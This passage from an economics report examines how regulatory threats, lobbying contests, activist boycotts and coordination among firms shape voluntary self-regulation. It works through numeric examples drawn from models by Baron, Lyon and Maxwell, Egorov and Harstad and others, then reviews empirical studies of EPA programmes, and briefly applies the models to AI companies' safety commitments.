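| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0384 | 0.1636 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0352 | 0.0117 | 0.1445 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 0.1771 |

The firm does best with exactly 0.25 units of self-regulation. That halves the law's chance of passing and cuts the firm's lobbying spending by more than 40 percent. The regulator's stake falls by three quarters, from 0.25 to 0.0625, because the first units of effort do the most good. The firm's stake falls by only a quarter, because the first units cost the least and the more expensive ones remain. The firm therefore has three times as much at stake as the regulator and outspends it three to one.

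In the earlier examples the blocking cost, B, was fixed, but here the firm lowers it by regulating itself. To hold the law to a 50% chance of passing, the firm has to match the regulator's spending, which takes 0.0625 with no self-regulation and 0.0117 with 0.25 units of it.

The two tools work together in that combining them saves the firm more than the sum of what each saves alone. If the firm couldn't lobby, the regulator would win with a token effort, and the firm would pay 0.25 whether it had volunteered nothing, 0.1 units or 0.4. Lobbying alone saves it 0.0625 and early effort alone saves it nothing, but together they save it about 0.105. (The zero is an extreme result of the formula, in which an unopposed dollar always wins. When pushing was expensive even without opposition, early effort did save the firm money on its own.) Baron's word "substitutes" also fits, since the firm buys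 less lobbying as it does more voluntarily. So a finding that lobbying falls as voluntary effort rises wouldn't show that firms treat the two as alternatives.

Early effort also benefits the public here if there is no agreement to negotiate. When the firm does nothing early, the two sides together spend 0.125, as much as an even chance of the law is worth to society. When it makes 0.25 units of effort, they spend less than 0.05. But a strong negotiator still loses from early effort, because the firm would agree to 0.43 units if it had done nothing and only 0.38 if it had already done 0.25.

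### When the opponent is a green lobby

*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) had already used a contest of this kind, in which a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete to influence the legislature. The threat is a pollution quota, and the contest determines its chance of passing. In the model, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the quota.

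As in Glachant's 2004 model, paying for lobbying makes a firm more willing to sign an enforceable agreement. If the law had a fixed 50% chance of passing and there were no lobbyists, an idle firm in the last example would sign for at most 0.35 units. The cost of lobbying raises that to 0.43. The 2004 paper argues that the result holds however lobbying is modeled, as long as it costs the firm something.

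Early effort may also do less to weaken a green lobby's push for a law than a regulator's. Suppose the lobby values every unit of effort at 1 and ignores what it costs firms. (This extends the last example and is not part of Glachant's model.) The law then has a 67 percent chance of passing if the firm does nothing early, and 0.25 units of early effort lower that only to 57 percent. The lobby values the remaining units as much as the first ones, whereas a regulator who weighs costs has less reason to pursue them as they get more expensive. The firm's best early effort drops to about 0.19 units and saves it under 4 percent of its total cost, compared with 23 percent against the regulator. So an industry whose main opponents are campaigners who ignore costs has much less reason to restrain itself early than one facing an agency that has to justify its rules by cost and benefit.

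### Lobbying for lax rules and profiting from good staff

In all of these models, a firm restrains itself because it fears a law. In De Bettignies and Robinson's model, the firm helps create the gap in the law that its own restraint then fills.

In the model, a firm can hire ordinary employees, who care only about pay, or responsible ones, who also care about society. Responsible employees know that if they turn the job down, somebody else will take it and do only the legal minimum, so they will accept lower pay if the firm lets them do more than the minimum. The lower the minimum, the more good they can do by taking the job, and the bigger the pay cut they will accept. The firm can therefore reduce its wage costs by paying the government to lower the minimum.

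Suppose again that V units of effort cost the firm V² and add V − V² to the social surplus, and that responsible employees value a dollar of social surplus at s = 50 cents. If the law requires nothing, the firm does best to let them do 0.167 units. That costs the firm 0.028 and adds 0.139 to the surplus, for which the employees give up 0.069 in pay. The firm gains about 0.04, even without pressure from customers or regulators.

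Whether it also pays to get rid of the rule depends on the government, which wants both votes and political contributions. Let g be the weight it puts on contributions and 1 − g the weight it puts on the public's welfare. To get a rule that costs society a dollar, the firm has to contribute (1 − g)/g dollars. If the legal minimum is already below what the responsible employees would do, lowering it so that it protects a dollar's less surplus brings the firm s dollars in lower pay. It therefore pays to go all the way and abolish the rule if s is more than (1 − g)/g, or

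g > 1/(1 + s)

With s at 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

| Weight on contributions g | Legal minimum if all staff are ordinary | Legal minimum if responsible staff are available | Effort with responsible staff | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.038 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.167 | +0.051 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.167 | +0.132 |

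(With ordinary staff, the firm does exactly the legal minimum.)

If the government is fairly hard to sway by lobbying, responsible staff make no difference. The firm gets the rule weakened somewhat, as it would have done anyway, and everyone obeys it. Just above the threshold, responsible staff do harm. At g = 0.7 they do 0.167 units where ordinary staff would have done 0.15, but society has lost the rule and the firm has spent a lot on removing it. If the government is very easy to sway, the rule would have been weak anyway, so losing it matters little and almost everything the staff do is a gain. In this example, the staff's effect changes from harmful to beneficial when g is about 0.74.

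The paper's welfare measure counts the employees' satisfaction and the government's political support as well as the effects on citizens and the firm. If one counts only the social surplus and the money wasted on influence, the same pattern appears, but the harmful range shrinks, ending at about 0.71. The exact boundary matters less than the general point that someone who sees a firm going well beyond the law must know what the law would have been to tell whether the public is better off.

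De Bettignies and Robinson cite a 2013 study by Nyborg and Zhang as evidence that responsible staff accept lower pay. In that study, firms with a strong reputation for responsibility paid 38 percent less than firms with a poor one. The difference shrank to about 24 percent after adjusting for industry and workforce composition. Some of the remaining difference could reflect factors that were not adjusted for, such as easier work or better job security.

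The argument applies quite directly to safety-minded staff at an AI company. A researcher who thinks "if I don't take this job, somebody less careful will" is making the comparison in the model, and weaker rules make that reasoning more persuasive. The company could then hire the researcher for less than a rival would have to pay, or keep someone who would otherwise leave. It could also sincerely support the researcher's safety work while lobbying against a law requiring the same work from every company.

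The effect may not be large. The firm in the model makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and so keeps the whole benefit, whereas scarce researchers with several offers could keep much of it for themselves. The employees in the model also don't mind that their employer lobbied for the lax rule. If employees wanted extra pay for this or resigned over it, the firm's gain would be offset, and safety-minded staff could become a reason to lobby less.

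### Whether early effort raises or lowers later lobbying

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a firm that has self-regulated is "tough" and spends more on lobbying if a contest follows, whereas in Fleckinger and Glachant's variant it spends less. Costs rise with effort in both models, so something else must explain the difference.

Much of the difference between the models comes from whether the law gives a firm credit for what it has already done. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the mandate comes on top of voluntary effort, so it costs more for a firm that has already done the cheapest units. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the law sets a total, including voluntary effort. Meeting a total of 0.5 units costs an idle firm 0.25, but costs a firm that has already done half of it only another 0.1875.

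It also matters, as in the comparison with Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model, whether lobbying makes a law milder or less likely to pass. If the law gives credit and lobbying only makes it milder, early effort has no direct effect on the firm's incentive to lobby. The last required unit, which the lobbyists are trying to remove, costs the same however many of the earlier units the firm did voluntarily. Combining the two assumptions gives four cases, each for a given amount of spending by the other side:

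| | Law gives credit for early effort | Law comes on top of early effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying makes the law milder | No direct effect | Firm fights harder |
| Lobbying makes the law less likely to pass | Firm fights less | Firm fights harder |

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* is in the top right, and Fleckinger and Glachant's variant is in the bottom left. A company could therefore be acting consistently when it supports a bill based on its existing practices and fights one that adds new duties to them.

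The other side's spending can upset this. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* concentrates on the case where one side's spending has little effect on how much the other side's dollars achieve. In a contest decided by shares of spending, that effect can be large, and both sides fight hardest when they are evenly matched. Early effort can then raise lobbying even if the law gives full credit for it. Suppose the regulator cares three times as much about welfare as before, so that the law starts out likely to pass:

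| Early effort V | Passage probability ρ | Firm's lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.029 |

A firm that doesn't self-regulate will probably lose, so it spends little on lobbying. At 0.15 units of self-regulation, it has a better chance and spends more. With further self-regulation, the regulator loses interest and the firm can cut its lobbying too. A firm that was free to choose would go to about 0.35 units and lobby less than if it had done nothing. Self-regulation increases its lobbying only if something, such as a shortage of time before the vote, stops the firm before it reaches that level.

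## Whether promises last and rival firms join in

Most of the models so far assume that the industry moves first, commits permanently and acts as a single decision-maker. Real firms often announce policies they could rewrite next year, and they watch their competitors. The four views differ partly because they rely on these assumptions to different degrees.

### If a firm can take its effort back

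According to *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a firm can make voluntary effort binding by advertising it so heavily that abandoning it would damage the firm's image. This probably binds the firm less than building the effort into equipment, since a firm can usually argue that circumstances have changed.

In Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, much depends on whether the industry's effort is binding. With a passage probability, ρ, of 0.9 and a mandate of 0.5 units, the industry volunteered 0.444 units at a cost of 0.198 to avoid a campaign that would have cost it 0.225. If the advocacy group thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the industry will drop its effort once the group has moved on to other issues, it discounts the promise by 10 percent, and the industry has to offer 0.494 units to satisfy it. If the chance of withdrawal is above about 12 percent, the industry would have to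 promise more than the law itself requires, and it does better to volunteer nothing.

A firm that cares only about profit would withdraw whenever it was safe. The group would expect this, so no promise would satisfy it. A revocable promise can still work if the group is able to push for the law again after a withdrawal. If the amounts in the example are yearly and the group needs a year to bring the law to a vote, the industry saves 0.198 for one year by withdrawing, then expects to pay 0.225 in every later year. It keeps its promise unless it discounts the future at more than about 14 percent a year. If the group needs three years, the limit drops to about 4 percent, and few companies have a discount rate that low.

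A revocable promise also lasts only if the threat stays strong. If an election cuts ρ from 0.9 to 0.05, the group is blockaded, and the industry can drop from 0.444 units to nothing without any response. Even a fall to 0.7 would be enough for the industry to abandon its promise, because at that level it prefers to risk the vote. An industry that has installed scrubbers, by contrast, keeps running them after the threat fades if they cost little to run. AI companies can rewrite their own safety commitments, so those commitments should weaken when the threat weakens, just as they strengthen when it grows.

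Glachant, in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, reaches a compatible conclusion about agreements that no court will enforce. They can improve on legislation when neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily and when lobbying Congress is very effective. Effective lobbying matters because it makes for a weak law, and even a shaky agreement may be better than that. Bryden et al. (2012) review voluntary agreements and note that some of the most effective ones are barely voluntary, with sanctions for firms that break them and substantial disadvantages for firms that stay out.

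The regulator has to keep its side of the bargain too. Delmas and Terlaak (2007) studied negotiated agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and found that they go ahead where regulators can credibly commit to them. Fragmented power and open access to policymaking make that commitment harder. A government with many places to start a law can therefore threaten an industry effectively but struggle to convince it that no law will follow.

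### Firm and regulator each waiting for the other

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2015; journal version 2017) keeps the assumption that self-regulation is irreversible but drops the assumption that the firm moves first. Either side can act at any moment, and the game between them ends when one does.

If the firm self-regulates, it pays c a year from then on, and the regulator gains s a year. If the regulator imposes a rule instead, paperwork and inspections cost the firm an extra d a year and the regulator an extra q. (The paper calls the firm's extra cost k, but this report uses k for the organising cost.) Both sides therefore prefer self-regulation to a rule, but the firm would most like to have neither.

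Neither the firm nor the regulator can have a predictable plan. If the firm were sure to self-regulate soon, the regulator would wait for it. But if the regulator were going to wait, the firm would have no reason to act. In the only equilibrium, each side might act at any time, at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting. A rate of 0.2 per year means roughly a 2 percent chance of acting in any tenth of a year.

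Let g be the rate at which the regulator acts and r the yearly discount rate. A cost that begins at an uncertain date, arriving at rate g, is worth g/(g + r) of the same cost beginning today. The firm is indifferent when

c = (c + d) × g/(g + r)

which gives g = rc/d. Let f be the rate at which the firm self-regulates. The regulator can have s − q now or wait for s, so it is indifferent when

s − q = s × f/(f + r)

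which gives f = r(s − q)/q. These match the rates in the paper's first proposition. The chance that self-regulation comes first is f/(f + g), and the average wait until one of them acts is 1/(f + g). With r at 0.05 and both s and c at 1, the results are:

| Regulator's extra cost q | Firm's extra cost d | Firm's rate f | Regulator's rate g | Chance that self-regulation comes first | Average wait |
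|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 6.7 years |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 4 years |

Regulation costs the regulator more in the second row than in the first, yet a rule is more likely to come before the firm acts. A regulator that finds rules costly will wait even for a slow firm, and the firm takes advantage by slowing down. In this respect, the model is consistent with the view that stronger threats bring more voluntary effort, if a "stronger" threat is one that costs the regulator less to carry out.

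The third row shows that doubling the burden a rule would put on the firm doesn't make it self-regulate any sooner. The firm fears the rule more, so the regulator can keep up the same pressure while acting half as often. Self-regulation is more likely to come first, but only because the regulator has slowed down, and the average wait until either acts gets longer.

The waiting cancels the whole benefit the regulator was supposed to get from self-regulation. In the first row, the game and an immediate rule are each worth 16 to the regulator in present value (the rule yields 0.8 a year, discounted at 5 percent). The firm gains because it expects to pay 20 instead of 30. Activists who value either kind of restraint at 1 a year lose because the game is worth about 17 to them, while an immediate rule would be worth 20.

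A firm that couldn't make a binding commitment would lose this advantage, because the regulator would have nothing to wait for and would impose the rule at once. So activists here would prefer that the firm couldn't bind itself.

I put less weight on the perverse effect of q than on the delay. The effect depends on the firm knowing how burdensome rules are for the regulator and adjusting to that. If q rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and the firm didn't notice, it would keep self-regulating at a rate of 0.2, and the regulator would wait for it to do so. Rules would become rarer, as common sense suggests. The regulator in the model can also act whenever it likes, which describes an agency with legal authority much better than a legislature that has to find the votes. And self-regulation is all or nothing, so the firm can't delay rules with partial measures.

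### What activists and boycotts change

In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company gave in after two months. Nestlé resisted a boycott over its marketing of infant formula for years, until governments stepped in. India, for example, effectively banned the company from promoting breast-milk substitutes in 2003. Egorov and Harstad use these cases to ask when activists' pressure leads a firm to restrain itself and when it leads to a law.

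With no regulator in the game, a boycott is a war of attrition. It costs the activists e a year and the firm more than self-regulation would, so each side continues only in the hope that the other will give up. If the activists value restraint at b a year, the firm gives in at the rate re/b. If they value restraint twice as much, the firm gives in half as fast, and a boycott that had an even chance of succeeding now has one chance in three.

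This happens because the activists can't commit at the start to a long boycott. Each day they decide again whether to continue, and those who care a lot will continue even when the firm is unlikely to yield soon. The paper mentions that even the Rainforest Action Network was almost ready to drop its campaign against Citigroup after several years. Then the bank's links to Enron damaged its reputation and made it more eager to settle.

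Once a regulator is added, a boycott speeds up the regulator rather than the firm. The firm's rate of self-regulation still has to leave the regulator indifferent, so it stays at r(s − q)/q with or without a boycott. Activists will boycott only if doing so brings some kind of restraint sooner, so the regulator must act faster. With the numbers in the first row of the table, and a boycott that costs the activists a fifth of what they stand to gain each year, the regulator's rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The chance that self-regulation comes before a rule falls from 67 to 54 percent.

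The argument shows what must be true if a costly boycott continues, but a boycott gives the regulator no reason to hurry, because the regulator in the model doesn't care about boycotts. In practice, a boycott might convince officials that voters are angry. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which the firm gives in as soon as a boycott starts, which looks more like Brent Spar.

In Baron's model, by contrast, activists push self-regulation beyond anything the legislature would require. In both models, it matters whether a company faces one kind of pressure or both. Hiatt (2019), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, found that American oil and gas firms under more pressure from activists responded less to political pressure, and vice versa. Political pressure led firms to adopt new practices internally, while activist pressure mostly changed how firms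 presented themselves.

### Firms that can't coordinate

A firm that restrains itself to prevent a law pays the whole cost of its effort, but every firm in the industry escapes the law. Proposition 2 of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* shows that firms acting separately can still preempt a law, though over a narrower range of organising costs than firms acting together.

The earlier contest shows why. It costs an idle industry 36, including 11 for lobbying, and a coordinated industry would volunteer up to 6 units to avoid it. Here, those costs are per firm.

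Now suppose two equal firms decide separately, and consumers care about their average effort. If one firm does 6 units and the other does nothing, the average is only 3, so consumers campaign. Because they already have some effort from the first firm, they win only 3.5 more units from each firm. The idle firm pays about 12 for those units and 11 for lobbying. That total of 23 is much less than the 36 it would pay to do its share, so it does nothing and the attempt at preemption fails.

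When each firm makes 5 units of effort, none gains by doing nothing. A firm that did nothing would face a mandate of 3.75 units and a total cost of 25, the same as the cost of 5 units of effort. Each firm cooperates because it knows that its own refusal would set off the campaign.

| How firms decide | Most effort each will make | Organising costs at which they can preempt |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 6.0 | 8 to 50 |
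| Two firms separately | 5.0 | 12.5 to 50 |
| Ten firms separately | 4.5 | 15 to 50 |
| Very many firms separately | 4.4 | 16 to 50 |

Most of the damage in this example comes from splitting the industry in two, and adding more firms makes much less difference. The paper is cautious about the effect of the number of firms, because having more firms increases free-riding but also changes how hard both sides lobby, and so how much effort is needed to keep consumers from lobbying. The paper cites a 1995 study by Arora and Cason that found more voluntary abatement in industries with many competitors than in concentrated ones.

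The second problem is trust. Even where two firms could both make the effort, each may do nothing because it expects the other to do nothing. A firm acting alone would have to do twice the required average, which in the example it would do only if the organising cost, k, were at least 24.5. Between 12.5 and 24.5, either both firms act or neither does. A trade association could help in this range just by assuring each member that the others will act. Below 12.5, assurance isn't enough, and the association would need some way to punish members who back out.

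But coordination can be legally risky. California's air regulator set up the Clean Truck Partnership with truck manufacturers to support its emissions rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission investigated it as a possible antitrust problem. According to Proskauer's *FTC Focus When Green Goals and Antitrust Law Collide*, the manufacturers and their trade association promised not to enforce the partnership or to make new agreements with state regulators that restrict supply or emissions beyond what state law allows.

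Columbia Law School's *The FTC Asserts (and Oversteps) its Antitrust Authority* (2025) argues against reading the FTC's powers so broadly, and says commitments on emissions are even further from the agency's proper business than commitments on supply. The European Commission, by contrast, added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines for cooperation between competitors in 2023. A company that says the law stops it from agreeing on restraint with its rivals may therefore have a stronger case in one jurisdiction than in another.

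### A few firms can carry the whole industry

In the last example, all the firms did the same amount. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models an industry in which some firms can take part while others stay out. A regulator sets an emissions target for the whole industry and promises that, if the industry misses it, the regulator will impose a tax just high enough to reach the target.

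Their simplest case has two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting emissions by x units costs x² dollars. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, which would require a tax of $4 a unit. Each firm would then cut 2 units at a cost of $4 and pay $32 in tax on the remaining 8, leaving it with $64.

If both firms volunteered, each would cut 2 units and earn $96. But if one firm volunteers, the other does better to stay out and keep its $100. The volunteer must then cut all 4 units itself to meet the industry's target, which leaves it with $84. It still volunteers, because otherwise it would face the tax and earn $64.

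With ten such firms and the same target per firm, the industry must cut 20 units. Four firms are enough if each cuts 5 units. Those four earn $75 each, while the other six earn $100 each. If one of the four left, the remaining three would have to cut almost 7 units each, at a cost of $44 per firm. They would rather accept the tax, which costs each firm only $36. Each of the four therefore knows that the programme would collapse if it left, and a fifth firm has no reason to join.

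Dawson and Segerson prove that a group like this always exists, and that it is the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. The industry therefore still reaches its target despite free-riding, but at a higher cost. The four firms spend $100 in total on cutting emissions, while ten firms cutting 2 units each would spend $40 in total. The industry still prefers the voluntary programme because it avoids the tax payments.

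The amount of free-riding depends on what the government threatens. If the government instead threatened a rule that each firm cut 2 units, with no tax, complying would cost each firm only $4. No firm would then volunteer to cut more than 2 units, so all ten would have to take part. A costlier threat can therefore lead to fewer firms making cuts, with each cutting more.

The proof doesn't determine which four firms volunteer. Each firm would rather be one of the six that stay out. No firm would volunteer alone, because it couldn't make the whole cut by itself, so nobody volunteering is also an equilibrium. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms would settle on the successful outcome because none of them does worse there than under the tax. That seems optimistic to me when the difference between volunteering and staying out is $25 a firm. In practice, large firms may end up volunteering because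 everyone expects them to. Dawson and Segerson quote a European Environment Agency survey that found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

The result also assumes that the regulator cares only about the total. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on American voters, activists and officials. Modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' demand for stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If campaigners object to the companies that stayed out, four very clean firms may not satisfy them.

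### Weak and strong threats in a model of disclosure

Suijs and Wielhouwer find that the strength of the threat determines whether firms share the effort of preventing regulation, leave it to one firm, or fail to prevent it. The threat in their model is a rule requiring companies to tell investors everything. The regulator imposes the rule only if investors would gain more than it costs to introduce and enforce, so the threat is stronger when those costs are lower.

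Two firms compete for an investor's money. Each decides in advance how accurate its report on its own prospects will be, from no better than a coin toss to always right. Suppose each firm independently has a 40 percent chance of returning $3 per dollar invested and otherwise returns nothing, while a safe investment returns $1. If the reports are uninformative, the investor expects $1.20 from investing a dollar in either firm. If both firms disclosed everything, the investor could choose a successful firm when there was one and the safe investment when there wasn't, for an expected return of $2.28. Compared with uninformative reports, a rule requiring full disclosure is therefore worth $1.08 per dollar invested.

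| Cost of the rule per dollar invested | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above $1.08 | The threat isn't credible, and firms disclose nothing useful |
| $0.98 to $1.08 | Both firms can deter the rule with equally informative reports |
| $0.36 to $0.98 | One firm discloses enough to deter the rule and the other stays vague |
| Below $0.36 | Firms fail to deter the rule |

(The second row requires managers who dislike volatile funding. Without that, one firm would always leave the disclosure to the other.)

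When the threat is weak, slightly better reports are enough and the firms can share the effort, but they can't keep sharing it as the threat grows. Once reports are about 57 percent accurate, an investor who sees two bad ones will choose the safe investment. A firm then attracts money only with a good report, and if both firms have one, the investor picks the firm whose report is more accurate. Each firm would gain by being slightly more accurate than its rival, so both keep improving until they reach full disclosure, which the rule would have required.

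One firm can still prevent the rule by itself. If only one firm discloses fully, the investor gets $1.92, because the investor chooses wrongly only when both firms are going to fail. The third row therefore extends down to $0.36, the difference between $1.92 and $2.28. Below $0.36, only full disclosure by both firms would satisfy the regulator.

The firm that stays vague does better in this example. If the rule costs $0.72, the other firm's reports must be 75 percent accurate. That firm gets a good report, and the investor's money, 45 percent of the time, and the vague firm gets the money the other 55 percent. Each manager would therefore rather the other firm be the one to disclose, so self-regulation could fail even though both want to prevent the rule. If investments are more likely to succeed than fail, the firm that discloses everything attracts the money more often instead, and investors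 can end up better off than under the rule because nobody has to pay for enforcing it.

Suijs and Wielhouwer mention a Dutch attempt to get property investment funds to regulate their own disclosure. The regulator required 75 percent of them to take part. Some funds were more willing than others, and after five years there was still no satisfactory agreement. Judging by their model, the regulator might have done as well by settling with a few large funds. In the model, most such failures are due to competition, since a single firm facing the same threat would probably deter the rule.

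### Firms that want the law for their rivals

Like DuPont with CFCs, a firm that has already restrained itself may want a law that would cost it less than its competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose firm A has made 5 units of effort that it cannot undo and firm B has made none. The cost of effort is again equal to its square. A law requires a total of M units and gives credit for earlier effort, so B's cost is M² and A's is only M² − 25. Suppose also that for every dollar the law costs B, A gains 30 cents from customers who switch. At a mandate of 5 units, A pays nothing and gains 7.5. It will support any mandate up to about 6 units and oppose anything stricter. If the law required new effort on top of what each firm had already done, A would oppose it at any level.

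Self-interest can therefore explain a company's support for a moderate bill, but it may not be the actual reason in a given case. *After the Retreat*, a discussion from the European Corporate Governance Institute, cites Anthropic's public support for AI regulation as an example of how internal company reform and outside regulation can reinforce each other. Self-interest and a sincere commitment to reform would lead a company to different positions only on a bill that hurt it more than it helped.

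Activists can use this. In a 2013 paper by Lyon and Salant, as Egorov and Harstad summarise it, activists force individual firms to restrain themselves to change how those firms lobby later. A firm that has had to cut its emissions will want the others to do the same.

One firm's voluntary effort can make a law more likely, although the same effort by the whole industry might have prevented it. In the earlier example based on Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model, opposition grew with the industry's losses, and a law that would cost the industry 36 had a 76 percent chance of passing. If half the industry already complies, the losses fall to 18 and the chance rises to 88 percent, even before the compliant firms start lobbying for the law.

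This depends on firm A's effort being irreversible. If A could drop its 5 units of effort, it would save 25, which is more than the 7.5 it gains from a law that holds B to the same standard. A would then have the same reason as B to oppose the law, so activists who had won a revocable promise from A would not have gained an ally.

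## What tests of the models have found

The main prediction of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* is that firms restrain themselves more where campaigning is cheaper. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested it by comparing industrial releases of 17 toxic chemicals across American states from 1988 to 1992. They could not measure each state's organising cost, k, directly, so they used the number of conservation group members per thousand residents as a stand-in. A state with many members already has volunteers, donors and mailing lists, so a campaign there should be cheap to start.

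The study weighted each pound of chemical by its toxicity, then divided the total by the value of the goods factories shipped so that a state wouldn't look careless just because it had a lot of industry. One more member per thousand residents was associated with about 31 fewer weighted pounds per thousand dollars of shipments, which is the direction the model predicts.

Montana was an outlier, and one extreme state can change the estimate considerably in a comparison of at most 50. Conservation group membership also reflects more than k, because people who join these groups probably complain to inspectors more often and vote for officials who enforce existing laws strictly. Firms might respond to either even if nobody was planning a new law.

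None of the study's measures of a state's political climate had a statistically significant effect. These measures are closer proxies for the passage probability, ρ, since a legislature that cares about the environment should be more likely to pass an environmental law. So the study supports the prediction about organising costs, but not the more common claim that firms make more effort when a law is more likely. It doesn't refute that claim either, because a study of so few states could easily miss a real effect.

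### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies that joined the programme made no enforceable commitment. The EPA invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996 the joiners cut their releases by 59 percent and the others by 43 percent.

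Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 325 manufacturing companies, about half of which had joined a voluntary pollution-reduction program. Companies were 12 percentage points more likely to join if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, were also more likely to join. The paper's coefficients imply that 10 percent more members would raise participation by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. (The paper gives those figures for a 1 percent difference, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Selling directly to consumers made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that companies joined to please environmentally minded customers.

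Among 319 companies, 10 percent higher Sierra Club membership was also associated with about 3 percent lower pollution releases. This company-level result agrees with the comparison of states, but it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is a loose standard.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme itself reduced pollution. The table sets Innes and Sam beside two studies of individual facilities, by Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, and by Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*. (The two Khannas are different economists.)

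| Study | Sample | Effect of joining on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Innes and Sam | 319 companies, 1989–95 | A cumulative cut of over 45% of joiners' average 1990 releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 facilities, of which 126 joined, 1991–95 | None detected |
| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 facilities, of which 1,033 joined, 1988–95 | Annual rate of reduction 35% higher |

The study that found no effect made the narrowest comparison. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants, all owned by companies that had joined, and compared the 126 that had also made their own commitments with the rest. The difference was small, with cuts of 46 percent at the 126 plants and 43 percent at the others. But a company could meet its commitment by making cuts at any of its plants, so that commitment may have led to cuts in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that a plant's own commitment had little effect,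 but weaker evidence about the effect of a company's commitment.

Bi and Khanna set out reasons why releases might also have fallen without the programme. The Montreal Protocol was already phasing out two of the chemicals, and releases of those two fell by 86 percent, compared with 40 percent for the other 15. Companies could also count cuts they had made since 1988. The chance to count earlier cuts doesn't seem to have been the main reason companies joined, since Innes and Sam found that those that later joined had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for the others.

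Some companies may have recycled more waste instead of producing less, but *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution.

Finally, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classed the 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and companies expected technology standards for them from 2000. This weakens the case that the programme caused the cuts, but it is consistent with the models, because a company that cuts early in anticipation of a standard is responding to a regulatory threat whether or not it has joined a voluntary programme.

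But Congress had already passed that law, so ρ was effectively one. Early cuts could prepare a company for the standard but probably couldn't prevent it. Almost every model, including Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, predicts high effort then, so the fall in releases doesn't show which model is right.

### Studies that measure a threatened rule

In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the pollutants in wastewater from metal-finishing shops, which plate and coat metal parts. In 2001 it proposed stricter limits that would cover more industries. Between the two proposals, it launched a voluntary programme for metal finishers, with targets for 2002 that included halving the metals they released to air and water. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) used this overlap to separate the effect of the regulatory threat from that of the programme, with data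 on 199 facilities, 65 of which had joined.

Over the whole period, joining brought little or no extra reduction in emissions, while the regulatory threat was associated with significant reductions by both members and non-members. In the later part of the period, though, members did better than non-members. Both groups responded strongly to the original proposal and again when the threat became stricter.

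This is a more direct test than those based on group membership, since the threat was a published proposal and its strictness, M, went up on a known date. The results favour the view that stronger threats bring more effort, but they are also compatible with the view that a strong threat can end voluntary effort. An agency that has formally proposed a rule under powers it already holds will probably adopt it, and in Lyon and Maxwell's model an industry that is 90 percent sure of losing keeps preempting even very strict mandates. Metal finishers might have reacted differently to even odds in a legislature.

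Another problem is that the proposed rule would have limited pollution in wastewater, while Brouhle and colleagues measured emissions to air. They did so partly because about 89 percent of the facilities reported no releases to surface water. Cleaner processes may reduce both, but a company trying to make this rule unnecessary would presumably have started with its wastewater.

In 2003 the EPA issued the final rule and exempted metal finishers from it. The agency's stated reason was that the rule would have closed half of the independent metal-finishing shops. That reason fits better with Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model, in which a rule becomes less likely to pass as the industry's losses from it rise, than with successful preemption, even though the industry had cut emissions before it was exempted.

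Threats from state governments have had similar effects. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies when states threatened to regulate their industry. Threats against other industries had the same effect. The models leave this out because each contains only one industry, but a company that sees a neighbouring industry threatened may reasonably expect to be threatened next. Disclosure costs less than cutting emissions, so the finding shows that threats prompt some response, but not that they prompt an expensive one.

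Aggarwal (2024), in *The Political Carbon Cycle*, used two decades of data on state governors and found that companies emitted more greenhouse gases when their headquarters state had a Republican governor. Evidence from close elections supports a causal reading, because states where one party barely won should otherwise resemble states where it barely lost.

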